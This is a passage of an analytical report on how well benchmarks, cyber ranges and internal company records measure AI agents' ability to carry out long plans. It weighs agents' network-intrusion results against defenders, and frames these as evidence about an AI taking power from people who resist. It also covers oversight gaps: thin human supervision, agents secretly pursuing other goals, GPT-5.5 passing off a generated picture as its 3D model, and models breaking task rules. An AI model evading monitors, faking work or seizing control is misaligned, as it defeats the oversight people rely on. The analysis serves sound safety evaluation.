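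In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. In May AISI announced that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends, but it could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

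The suite was barely hard enough to measure these two models. Its longest task takes experts 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Without that limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The published trend therefore describes what models can do with a fixed and fairly small number of tokens.

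### Thirty-two steps, twenty hours

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attack and defence. AISI's early ranges give the agent initial access to a network in which exploiting one weakness opens the way to the next. The range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. Gaining control of the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

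AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never completed the range. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

A task-horizon calculation would treat all of Opus 4.6's attempts as failures at a 20-hour task, the same as an attempt that never got past the first step. Counting steps captures partial progress, which matters in a break-in because an intruder may get what it wants long before it controls everything.

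A step count can't be converted into hours, because the steps differ in length, and it is a poor guide to the chance of finishing. Suppose all 32 steps were equally hard and the first failure ended the attempt. A model that averaged 16 steps would then get each step right about 95% of the time and finish 22% of its attempts. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten attempts, which would happen to such a model 9% of the time. That could have been bad luck, but a few hard steps that stop the model nearly every time would explain it better.

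METR's software horizons match the range results for Mythos Preview but not for Opus 4.6. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, Mythos Preview's horizon of about 16 hours implies a 44% chance of completing a 20-hour task, which fits its 3 completions in the first ten attempts and 6 in the next ten. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon implies a 38% chance, but it failed all ten attempts, which would happen less than 1% of the time at that rate. Its horizon estimate is uncertain, though, and the true value could be as low as 5 hours, which would raise the chance of ten failures to 11%.

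AISI's own long tasks were a worse guide to performance on the 20-hour range. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were almost perfect on tasks of 8 to 12 hours, yet they failed four to seven of every ten attempts at the range, even with a budget forty times as large. The range had no opponent, so the difficulty probably came from linking many steps together. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or repair their own errors.

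AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on the range "The Last Ones". DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse than the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the range. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also notes that when a model stalls, the step count doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill for that step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

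On undefended networks, then, models rank in roughly the same order on separate tasks as they do on the ranges. But scores on separate tasks don't reliably predict how often a particular model will finish a particular range.

### No alarms and no guards

The agents attacking "The Last Ones" faced no active defenders (people or programs that notice an attack and respond to it) and none of the defensive software that companies often run. They also faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but said it could not be sure the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

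No failure can expose the agent in these ranges, so *d* in the earlier formula for repeated attempts is zero. If each of the 32 steps carried a 2% chance of triggering an alarm that permanently removed the agent, Mythos Preview's 60% completion rate would fall to 31%. With a 5% chance per step, it would fall to 12%. The alarm probabilities are invented, and an agent that knew about the alarms might behave more carefully. But the ranges don't reward caution, so they don't measure how well agents can avoid attention.

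### A hardened network falls

AISI then spent five months building a more secure range, called Zero Energy, with no planted route to its goal. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) announced on December 1 that two had. With their safeguards against hacking switched off, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol, only a few months older than GPT-6 Astra, never solved it.

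Nobody would expect such a sudden change from a smoothly growing horizon. On the logistic curve with a slope of 1, a model's horizon has to grow 361-fold for its chance of completing a task to rise from 5% to 95%, but a horizon that doubles every four months grows only about twofold in a few months. The difference is probably that a horizon averages over many tasks, while a range is a single task, and models tend to pass or fail a single task consistently, as GPT-5 mostly did in METR's tests. Someone responsible for a particular network therefore can't tell from the trend when a model will be able to break into it.

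Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios but only 19 of 197 challenges in another collection.

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that it had no security team and no incident response by people or AI. The network was small, had no real users and lacked the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

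The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the range's design, called the result a significant step up. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that it is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

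GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours per attempt. A security team would have had 5 hours 18 minutes to notice even its fastest attempt.

### A live network whose guards stood aside

In late 2025, researchers at Stanford and two other institutions asked ten professional testers and several AI agents to look for weaknesses in a university's real computer science networks, which have about 8,000 machines (Lin, Jones et al., 2025, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*). They worked with the university's permission, and the comparison covered ten hours of work. Serious or technically difficult findings scored higher.

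ARTEMIS, a harness the researchers built to direct several agents at once, came second overall in its better configuration. It scored 95.2, compared with 111.4 for the best human, and 9 of its 11 reports were valid. Most of the existing agents did worse than most of the people. Three found nothing, two of them because they refused the task.

The harness mattered far more on the live network than on short tests. On Cybench, a set of isolated security challenges, GPT-5 succeeded 48.6% of the time in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in an older harness called CyAgent. On the live network, it scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. An evaluator who had compared the harnesses only on Cybench would have seen little reason to prefer ARTEMIS and would have badly underestimated what GPT-5 could do on a live network. Anyone who uses short tasks to rule out a plan risks the same mistake.

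After finding a weakness, the best human testers were also more likely to follow it up and look for something more serious, whereas ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on. Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses that people had found but it had missed. With enough help it found each of them at least once, so it had more trouble recognising opportunities than using them.

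The university had active defenders, but they knew about the test and let through suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Professional tests also usually last one or two weeks, and the sample was too small for firm statistical conclusions. The study is good evidence that agents can find weaknesses in a real network, but it doesn't show whether they could have exploited those weaknesses with the staff trying to stop them.

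### The same attacker with and without a defender

RAND, an American research institute, recommends in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that evaluators add active defenders to their tests. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues did this in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026), using a second AI agent as the defender. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every defended run. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, where most of the researchers work.

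They used two kinds of range. In one-hour sessions on simpler networks, they counted the targets that the attacker captured. In longer exercises on ranges built for companies and armed forces, they counted the machines it took over:

| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defends | alias2-mini defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, one hour | 6 of 6 targets | 0 | 0 |
| 30 machines, one hour | 20 of 30 targets | 0 | 0 |
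| Company | 11 of 13 machines in 4 h 11 min | 6 of 13 in 12 h 9 min | 11 of 13 in 4 h 45 min |
| Two linked organisations | 16 machines in about 48 hours | 0 in 6 h 53 min | 0 in 4 h 39 min |

In the one-hour sessions, the zeros occurred when defenders covered all 30 machines. A defender on only one machine made almost no difference.

The attacker is the same model in every cell of the table, with a 12-hour software horizon, but its results ranged from none of the network to most of it. Because the horizon was constant, it can't explain that variation. This is the most direct evidence so far that a horizon leaves out something essential about a plan that faces an opponent.

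The size of the effect is much less certain. On the company network, the figure of 11 machines comes from the better of the attacker's two undefended sessions. In the other, several machines crashed and the attacker took over only 6, the same number as against the Opus 4.6 defender. The longer time is stronger evidence, but it comes from a single defended session, and the attacker still gained control of the company's central accounts.

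For the two linked organisations, the attacker had 48 hours over several sessions without a defender, but less than 7 hours with one. The shortest undefended session lasted 4 hours 10 minutes and gave the attacker 3 machines, so comparing 3 machines with zero is fairer than comparing 16 with zero. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also found that much of alias2-mini's defence there missed the actual attack, and that most of the protection came from strong passwords and other existing safeguards.

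The defenders had the advantage of knowing the network's layout and holding administrators' passwords, as real defenders would. In the longer exercises, they also had 30 minutes to prepare before the attack began, which a real security team might not get. On the 30-machine network, they won partly by making the servers unreachable, which would also have halted a real company's business.

Having a defender did not guarantee protection. On the company network, alias2-mini detected the attacker within about 20 minutes, but it left the most important weaknesses open and locked itself out of its own machine in the fourth hour. Opus 4.6 took roughly two hours to detect the attacker and also made a serious mistake, which let the attacker recover a password that the defender had just changed. With the linked organisations, however, Opus 4.6 detected the attack in 32 minutes and contained it in 48.

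GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt at Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes, far longer than those reaction times, which suggests that a competent defender could have intervened. That defender might not have noticed a more capable attacker, however. All the defended sessions used the same attacking model, so they don't show whether a model with a longer horizon does better against the same defender.

A defender makes an attack harder, so its absence from a range mainly makes success weaker evidence that a model could break into a defended network. Failure on an undefended range is still fairly good evidence that the model couldn't, though that conclusion may not hold for long, given the few months between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

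### Targets that nobody is watching

All this matters less if most real targets resemble AISI's undefended ranges, and many do. Haigh pointed out that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* describes an NCSC annual report that blames long-standing neglect of basic protections, and says 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways. Even a careful organisation can have gaps. When AISI used several recent models to examine a test copy of its own systems, all of them found faults worth fixing.

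Attackers also appear to have begun using autonomous tools. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, relaying TechCrunch, describes several incidents since September in which attackers used such tools to get into organisations and disrupt their work. The tools exploited old, simple weaknesses, but much faster than people would have.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* cites sceptics who argue that GPT-5.5 is about as good as Mythos Preview on many security benchmarks, yet its launch has not led to a catastrophe so far. This is weak evidence about capability, since the released model had safeguards and few people may have tried to use it for a major attack. But it does suggest that turning success on a range into large-scale harm takes time and other resources.

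The missing defenders matter much less for ordinary crime, because weak targets are common and a criminal can choose whom to attack. They matter more when a plan depends on breaking into particular organisations. Suppose an agent can break into 90% of ordinary companies but only 10% of well-guarded ones. If any ordinary company will do, the agent has a 99.9% chance of succeeding within three attempts. But if its plan requires breaking into both a particular ordinary company and a particular well-guarded one, its chance is 9%.

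An attempt to take power from people who resist would be more like the second plan, because some of the organisations in its way, such as AI companies and armed forces, are among the most likely to monitor their networks. The agent would also have to keep what it gained. In AISI's tests, an attempt ends when the model reaches its goal, but a real organisation that discovers an intruder can disconnect machines, restore backups and call for help.

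## Records of AI agents at real work

AISI chose the goal of every cyber range and ended each attempt when the model reached it. Model developers have records of work that nobody designed as a test, because their researchers give agents tasks all day. Some of these requests are vague, the tools sometimes break, and the person asking needs the result. OpenAI and Google have published success rates by task length from their internal work. At both companies, the tasks that agents reliably complete are much shorter than benchmark horizons suggest.

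### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI published its first figures, for January to July, on September 6, 2026. They cover its whole research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI system that OpenAI calls an agentic classifier judged whether the agent had done what the researcher asked. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It did not explain who or what made these estimates, or whether the imagined person already knew the company's code.

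OpenAI's figures include only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine, and leave out any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Excluding the uncertain cases could change the success rate a great deal. Suppose 50 of 100 tasks have a clear outcome and the agent succeeds at 23 of them, or 46%. The true rate for all 100 tasks could be anywhere from 23% to 73%. The missing tasks are probably messier than the rest, since it is harder to tell whether a research plan succeeded than whether a program runs.

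In the September figures, a task counts as a success even if a person helped. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. In November, OpenAI instead reported how often agents finished tasks on their own. That rate doubled to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, as mentioned earlier, and rose from 13% in March to 35% in October on tasks of four to eight hours.

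The November figures are more comparable to METR's because METR's agents get no help during a task. But if OpenAI counts every task with an intervention as a failure, its rates somewhat understate how often the agents could finish alone. A researcher might step in because of a change of mind, leaving it unclear whether the agent would have finished without help.

Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. In the table, the rates for technical questions and for building environments come from a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the others from OpenAI:

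| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

On METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1, success falls from 79% to 25% when a task becomes 11 times longer. Length may explain some of the difference in the table, since technical questions are often quick to answer. But the time a task takes people leaves much of an agent's chance of success unexplained.

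### Sixteen minutes and nine minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used these records to test the benchmark trend. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates of the same horizons are 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly nine and six hours. Naam inferred the benchmark-based figures, rather than measuring them directly, from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and the rule of thumb that five points on the index double METR's 80% horizon.

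Google published its chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Naam describes the chart as very similar to OpenAI's but limited to one period, so it can't show a trend. The model's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, but says some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. The nine- and 16-minute figures are a poor basis for ranking the two companies, because Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upward and each company's researchers ask for different things.

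OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check of the 16 minutes. The table below fits a logistic curve to the two rates for each month, placing the groups at their geometric midpoints of 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| Month | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2 h 13 min | 16 minutes |

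The close agreement with Naam is partly luck. His figure includes an upward adjustment that this calculation lacks, and this calculation extends the curve far below two hours without data on shorter tasks. If the October rate for tasks of two to four hours had been 48% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would be 26 minutes.

The table also shows that the gap depends on the success rate. A nine-hour benchmark horizon at 80% corresponds to about 35 hours at 50%, again with a slope of 1. That is 16 times the October figure of 2 hours 13 minutes, so the gap at 50% is half as large as the gap Naam emphasises.

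The horizon's growth depends even more on the success rate. In the table, the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, which is close to recent estimates of METR's trend. The 80% horizon would take more than a year and a half to double at its pace in the table. This fits Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

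The reason may be that OpenAI's figures combine very different kinds of work. If agents quickly get better at some kinds and hardly improve at others, the 50% horizon can rise steeply while the 80% horizon barely changes. If an agent failed a fifth of the requests regardless of their length, its 80% horizon would be zero, even if it could complete very long tasks among the rest. Sixteen minutes is therefore a reasonable estimate for a manager who might hand over any task that comes up, but it is not a limit on how long a task agents can do reliably in the work they are good at.

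### Insider time and newcomer time

People at OpenAI who estimate how long a task takes may well have in mind a colleague who has worked on the code for years, whereas METR times newcomers. In repairs to METR's own software, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code.

If OpenAI's estimates assume an insider, 16 minutes of insider work would take a newcomer between 1 hour 20 minutes and 4 hours 48 minutes. Naam's 33-fold gap shrinks to between about twofold and sevenfold, and Google's 41-fold gap to between about twofold and eightfold. The 16-fold gap at 50% success shrinks to about threefold at most, and the difference between insiders and newcomers could explain all of it.

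Naam acknowledges that experts might be up to ten times faster than the skilled programmers METR has in mind, but notes that his gaps are more than tenfold. Dividing them by ten leaves a factor of about three for OpenAI and four for Google.

Even that correction may be too large. The contractor ratio comes from a handful of repairs in one organisation, and inside knowledge probably helps less with a general question about statistics than with a bug in an unfamiliar codebase. If the estimator had a newcomer in mind, no correction is needed and the full 33-fold gap remains. The benchmark horizons are also reliable only to within a factor of two or so at this length, so the gap that remains after the insider correction could be anywhere from nothing to 13-fold.

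OpenAI could narrow this range by choosing a few dozen tasks from its records and timing both insiders and newcomers on them. Until then, the records are good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what agents do unaided at these companies, but weak evidence of the size of the gap.

### Bad requests and wrong grades

An agent can also fail because the request was ambiguous or impossible, or because its tools broke. Naam's 16-minute figure already accounts for these failures, so using them to shrink the 33-fold gap further would count them twice.

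If 10% of the requests were impossible to fulfill, an agent that succeeded at 72% of all requests would have succeeded at 80% of the possible ones. On the October curve above, the task length at which agents succeed 72% of the time is nearly twice the length for 80%. Counting impossible requests as failures could therefore cut the measured 80% horizon nearly in half.

An evaluator assessing whether an agent could carry out an open-world plan has some reason to prefer the figure without this allowance. An employee can fairly blame a failure on an unclear request, but an agent pursuing its own plan would have to cope with vague goals and broken tools, and find out for itself which parts of the plan are impossible.

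Grading mistakes could also lower the measured 80% horizon, and Naam's adjustment doesn't cover them. If the classifier wrongly fails one success in ten and wrongly passes one failure in ten, an agent that appears to succeed 80% of the time really succeeds 87.5% of the time. With a slope of 1, its true 80% horizon is 1.75 times as long as the measured one. Random errors in the estimated task lengths tend to have a similar effect, because they put some long tasks into the groups for short ones.

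The classifier could also consistently overestimate how often agents succeed. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. If the classifier misses many of those mistakes, the true success rates are lower than the published ones.

### The tasks people choose to hand over

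METR gives every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate to agents, and their choices can change from month to month. OpenAI warned that such changes may explain part of the rise in the agents' success, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports.

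In principle, such changes in the mix of tasks could explain the whole increase. Suppose an agent succeeds at 70% of routine three-hour tasks and 10% of unusual ones. If routine tasks make up 22% of what researchers hand over, the agent's overall success rate is 23%. If they make up 60%, the rate is 46%, even though the agent is no better than before.

OpenAI's September figures suggest that something like this happened to some extent. Between January and August, agents' output grew in every category of research work, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring training runs, the kinds of work at which agents succeed most often. However, OpenAI measured output by the amount of text agents produced, which doesn't show how many tasks of each kind researchers handed over.

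Other changes would have had the opposite effect. OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which are presumably harder. If researchers respond to each improvement by delegating harder tasks, the success rate can stay flat while the agents get much better. An agent whose success rate rose from 70% to 90% on routine tasks and from 10% to 30% on unusual ones would still succeed on 46% of tasks overall if routine tasks fell from 60% to 27% of the total.

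Selection affects the level of the horizon as well as its growth. Researchers who expect an agent to fail will often do the work themselves, so success on delegated tasks probably overstates how well the agent would do on all the work at OpenAI. The bias might be reversed for short tasks, because someone who could do a job in ten minutes may not bother to write a request for it unless they are already stuck. That would make the short tasks in the records unusually hard and lower the 80% horizon in particular.

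The records alone can't show whether the models or the researchers changed. OpenAI could find out by keeping a random sample of old requests, along with the code as it stood at the time, and giving the same sample to each new model. This would be something like a benchmark made of real work, including ordinary unclear requests.

### Short horizons and large effects

Naam uses little data from Anthropic because, he argues, the company has not released records as detailed as OpenAI's. METR's study of Anthropic, mentioned earlier, drew on internal data and about 15 interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, quotes its main findings. METR estimated that the pace had doubled relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic removed most of the evidence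 that METR found most informative.

Anthropic told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assistance and less from fully autonomous work, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. If assistance was the main source, agents can have a large effect on research even when their unaided task horizons are short, because researchers can notice an agent's failures and redirect it.

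This limits the reassurance to be drawn from Naam's figures about dangerous plans. A 16-minute horizon at 80% reliability is some evidence that an agent could not carry out a long plan alone. It is much weaker evidence that a group of people using agents could not, because they can check and correct the agents' work, as Anthropic's researchers do.

### Unclear goals and helpful colleagues

Real requests are better evidence than benchmarks of how agents handle goals as people state them. But people set nearly all the goals in these records. When OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. That measure may understate agents' influence, since a one-sentence decision about what to research can lead to thousands of lines of code.

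Infobae reports that, in interviews at OpenAI, researchers who worked on pretraining (the first stage of building a model) attributed all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people. The records therefore contain few examples of agents making such choices themselves.

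The records contain more evidence about situations that change while the agent works. METR counts a changing environment as one kind of mess, but OpenAI's agents succeed most often at monitoring training runs, which change all the time. A changing environment is evidently not much of an obstacle when the signs of trouble are familiar. But an opponent, unlike a failing training run, might hide those signs to avoid being stopped.

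Nobody in these records is trying to make the agent fail. A colleague who sees an agent going wrong corrects it, while a defender who noticed a hostile agent making the same mistake would shut it down. Counting only unaided successes excludes those corrections, but the researchers still cooperated by giving the agents access to the company's files and computers, and they had every reason to describe the task well.

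The success rate also measures only whether the agent did what the researcher asked. If an agent completed the request while secretly pursuing something else, the classifier could still record a success, and a high rate would reflect the agent's skill without showing what else it had done.

The records give some idea of how closely people watch their agents. In October, agents worked about 46 hours per researcher per day, the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days. A researcher who spent eight hours a day supervising them would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. According to iXBT, by mid-October more than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers were running at least 16 agents at once. OpenAI has also expanded its automated monitoring, but the success rates don't show how often people or automated monitoring would catch an agent that was trying to avoid detection.

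## Economic value and remote labor as alternative yardsticks

The success rates from OpenAI and Google describe work for colleagues, who can correct an agent or ignore a bad result. A client who pays for a finished product is harder to please and may reject it for breaking an unwritten requirement. Prices also provide a single scale for comparing a logo, a floor plan and a computer program. Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, chose freelance work for a benchmark because each job comes with a clear brief, a price and a finished result. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* instead introduced a benchmark of tasks from key occupations in the industries that contribute most to gross domestic product.

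If paid work is closer to the open world than METR's software tasks are, success at paid work may be better evidence of whether a model can carry out plans that face opposition. That depends on what the benchmark makers had to remove to turn the work into a test.

### Would a client accept it?

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests agents on whole freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork, added some from elsewhere and kept 240 projects, including product animations, architectural drawings, music and data analysis. The freelancers reported spending an average of 28.9 hours per project, with a median of 11.5. The average price was $633 and the median was $200.

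An agent receives the brief and the input files and must deliver everything the client ordered. Three people compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent passes if a majority decide that its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects the agent passes.

The best agent at launch in October 2025, a commercial product called Manus, automated six projects, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the total value. This is weak evidence that agents do worse on expensive jobs, because most of the projects are cheap and a random six could easily be worth as little. Across all the agents, 36% of the deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files, and some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes.

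The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to get when nearly everything fails. Two judges who each passed 3% of the work at random would agree 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also audited every deliverable the judges had passed, which protects against false successes better than high agreement does.

Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, dates the increase to July and gives the best score as 16.1%. More recently, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% (51 of 240 projects) and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% (50 of 240).

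Some of the rise came from giving agents more time and better tools. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that agents in the first tests had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. The launch score therefore probably understated what models could do.

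The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent. It tuned this judge on older models, for which the judge and people agreed on an overall pass rate of about 3%. But the judge gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate from human judges. A possible reason is that some of GPT-5.5's work looked better than it was. In one project, it submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, supposedly showing its 3D model, but the picture came from an image generator and the 3D model was malformed. Only someone who opened the 3D model would have noticed. A human client would reject this work, so it counts as a failure, but an agent trying to get past a careless inspector might need the same ability to make flawed work look good.

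### Experts compare the documents

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quotation for medical equipment or a report on an insurance claim. People who work in each occupation wrote its tasks, which take professionals about seven hours on average. According to Epoch AI, an expert compares the model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and judges whether the model wins, ties or loses.

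In its launch results, *GDPval* reports that experts preferred Claude Opus 4.1's work to a professional's, or called it a tie, 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties. These percentages measure how often experts liked the model's document at least as much as the professional's, not how many jobs the model can do. If two equally good professionals tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% of the comparisons and score 57%. A score of 74% also doesn't show how bad the model's work was in the other 26% of comparisons, and one disastrous insurance report could cost more than several good ones save.

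Both benchmarks give the agent almost everything it needs. In RLI, the freelancer who completed the project supplied the brief and the files, and Mazeika and colleagues followed up when something was missing. The brief may therefore already contain answers to questions the freelancer had to ask the client. GDPval tasks come with reference files, though some also require web research.

*APEX–Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) restores some of the clutter of real office work. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. An agent works in a simulated office whose files include duplicates and documents from unrelated projects, and another AI model checks its answer against a list of required facts. Experts need only about two hours per task, but the best score in February 2026 was 30%, from Claude Opus 4.6.

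Opus 4.6 also led RLI at that time, with 4%. METR estimates its software horizon at 12 hours. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, that implies 86% success on two-hour tasks and 51% on tasks of RLI's median length. Its actual scores on both benchmarks were far lower. Some of the shortfall comes from clumsy harnesses, and the APEX-Agents tasks were revised to make them harder for models. Even so, the model's software horizon did not extend to work in these fields.

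### Two thousand files

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released the GDPx benchmark on November 2, 2026. The firm's objection to GDPval, which motivated GDPx, is that the prompts supply all the context, while finding the context is a large part of a real job. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini 4 Carbon sfiora Claude Opus 5.5 ma costa un terzo* reports that GDPx has 206 tasks. Fourteen companies that sell training data to AI developers wrote the tasks, which cover 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law, biology and security.

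One finance assignment resembles the hostile bid that this report uses as an example throughout. Under30CEO, a business site, describes a mock private equity deal in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The agent has to find the facts it needs among some 2,000 files, as a junior employee would. The assignment is a realistic version of the analysis behind a takeover, but it has no opponent trying to block the deal.

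Agents have up to eight hours per task and mostly work in their developer's commercial harness. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Carbon scored above zero in finance. The ranking is less certain than the finding that scores are low. Each field has equal weight and about 19 tasks on average, so one task is worth roughly half a point, and Opus 5.5 leads Carbon by about two tasks' worth of points.

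Safety filters also affected the results. Astra comes first if security, biology and alignment, the three fields in which filters blocked some of the work, are excluded. A buyer may reasonably count a refusal as a failure, but an evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous plan can't, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model would have succeeded. In 196 of 200 security trials, the models broke at least one of the task's rules, a result that bears on behaviour more than skill. It is unclear from the press accounts which rules they broke or how serious the breaches were.

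It is also easy to read too much into a low GDPx score because agents fail a task for any shortfall that the graders consider important. A junior banker working alone for eight hours might fail many of these tasks too, but the accounts give no human pass rate for them. The scores are therefore weaker evidence that people find this work easy than that agents find it much harder than GDPval's tasks.

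### Price, time and difficulty

SWE-Lancer, the collection of freelance programming jobs mentioned earlier, measures a model by what it would have earned. METR's January post noted that the price of a job did not predict whether a model would succeed. The Center for AI Safety has since found the same for how long a job takes people. On RLI, the models' success rates stay flat or rise slightly as projects get longer.

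The narrow range of project lengths can't easily explain why the success rate doesn't fall as projects get longer. If a model passes 16% of projects that take 11.5 hours, then on METR's curve with a slope of 1, it should pass about 66% of projects a tenth as long and 2% of projects ten times as long. A difference that large would show up even in a small sample. RLI gives no time horizon because its curve doesn't fall. A flat line at 16% never crosses 50%, and a rising one would imply that a model can do only tasks above a certain length.

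Brand and Burnham observe that the hours freelancers reported for RLI correlate well with what clients paid them, so both seem to be reasonable measures of human effort on those projects. But human effort is a less reliable measure of how hard a project is for a machine. The Center for AI Safety notes that transcribing music is quick for a skilled professional but beyond current models, while digital art that takes a person hours takes a model minutes. Prices can miss these differences because they reflect which skills are scarce among people, and models lack different skills.

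METR's approach could still work within a single field. Suppose a model passes 40% of short coding projects and 30% of long ones, but only 8% of short animation projects and 4% of long ones. If coding makes up 25% of the short projects and 46% of the long ones, the model passes about 16% of projects at both lengths. Longer projects are harder in both fields, but the pooled pass rates don't show this. The Center for AI Safety accepts that longer tasks are harder for models in some fields, including coding.

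SWE-Lancer is harder to explain this way because all its jobs are in software, though differences between kinds of programming might produce the same effect. Until someone measures how long the jobs take people, nobody can tell whether that time would have predicted success where price did not.

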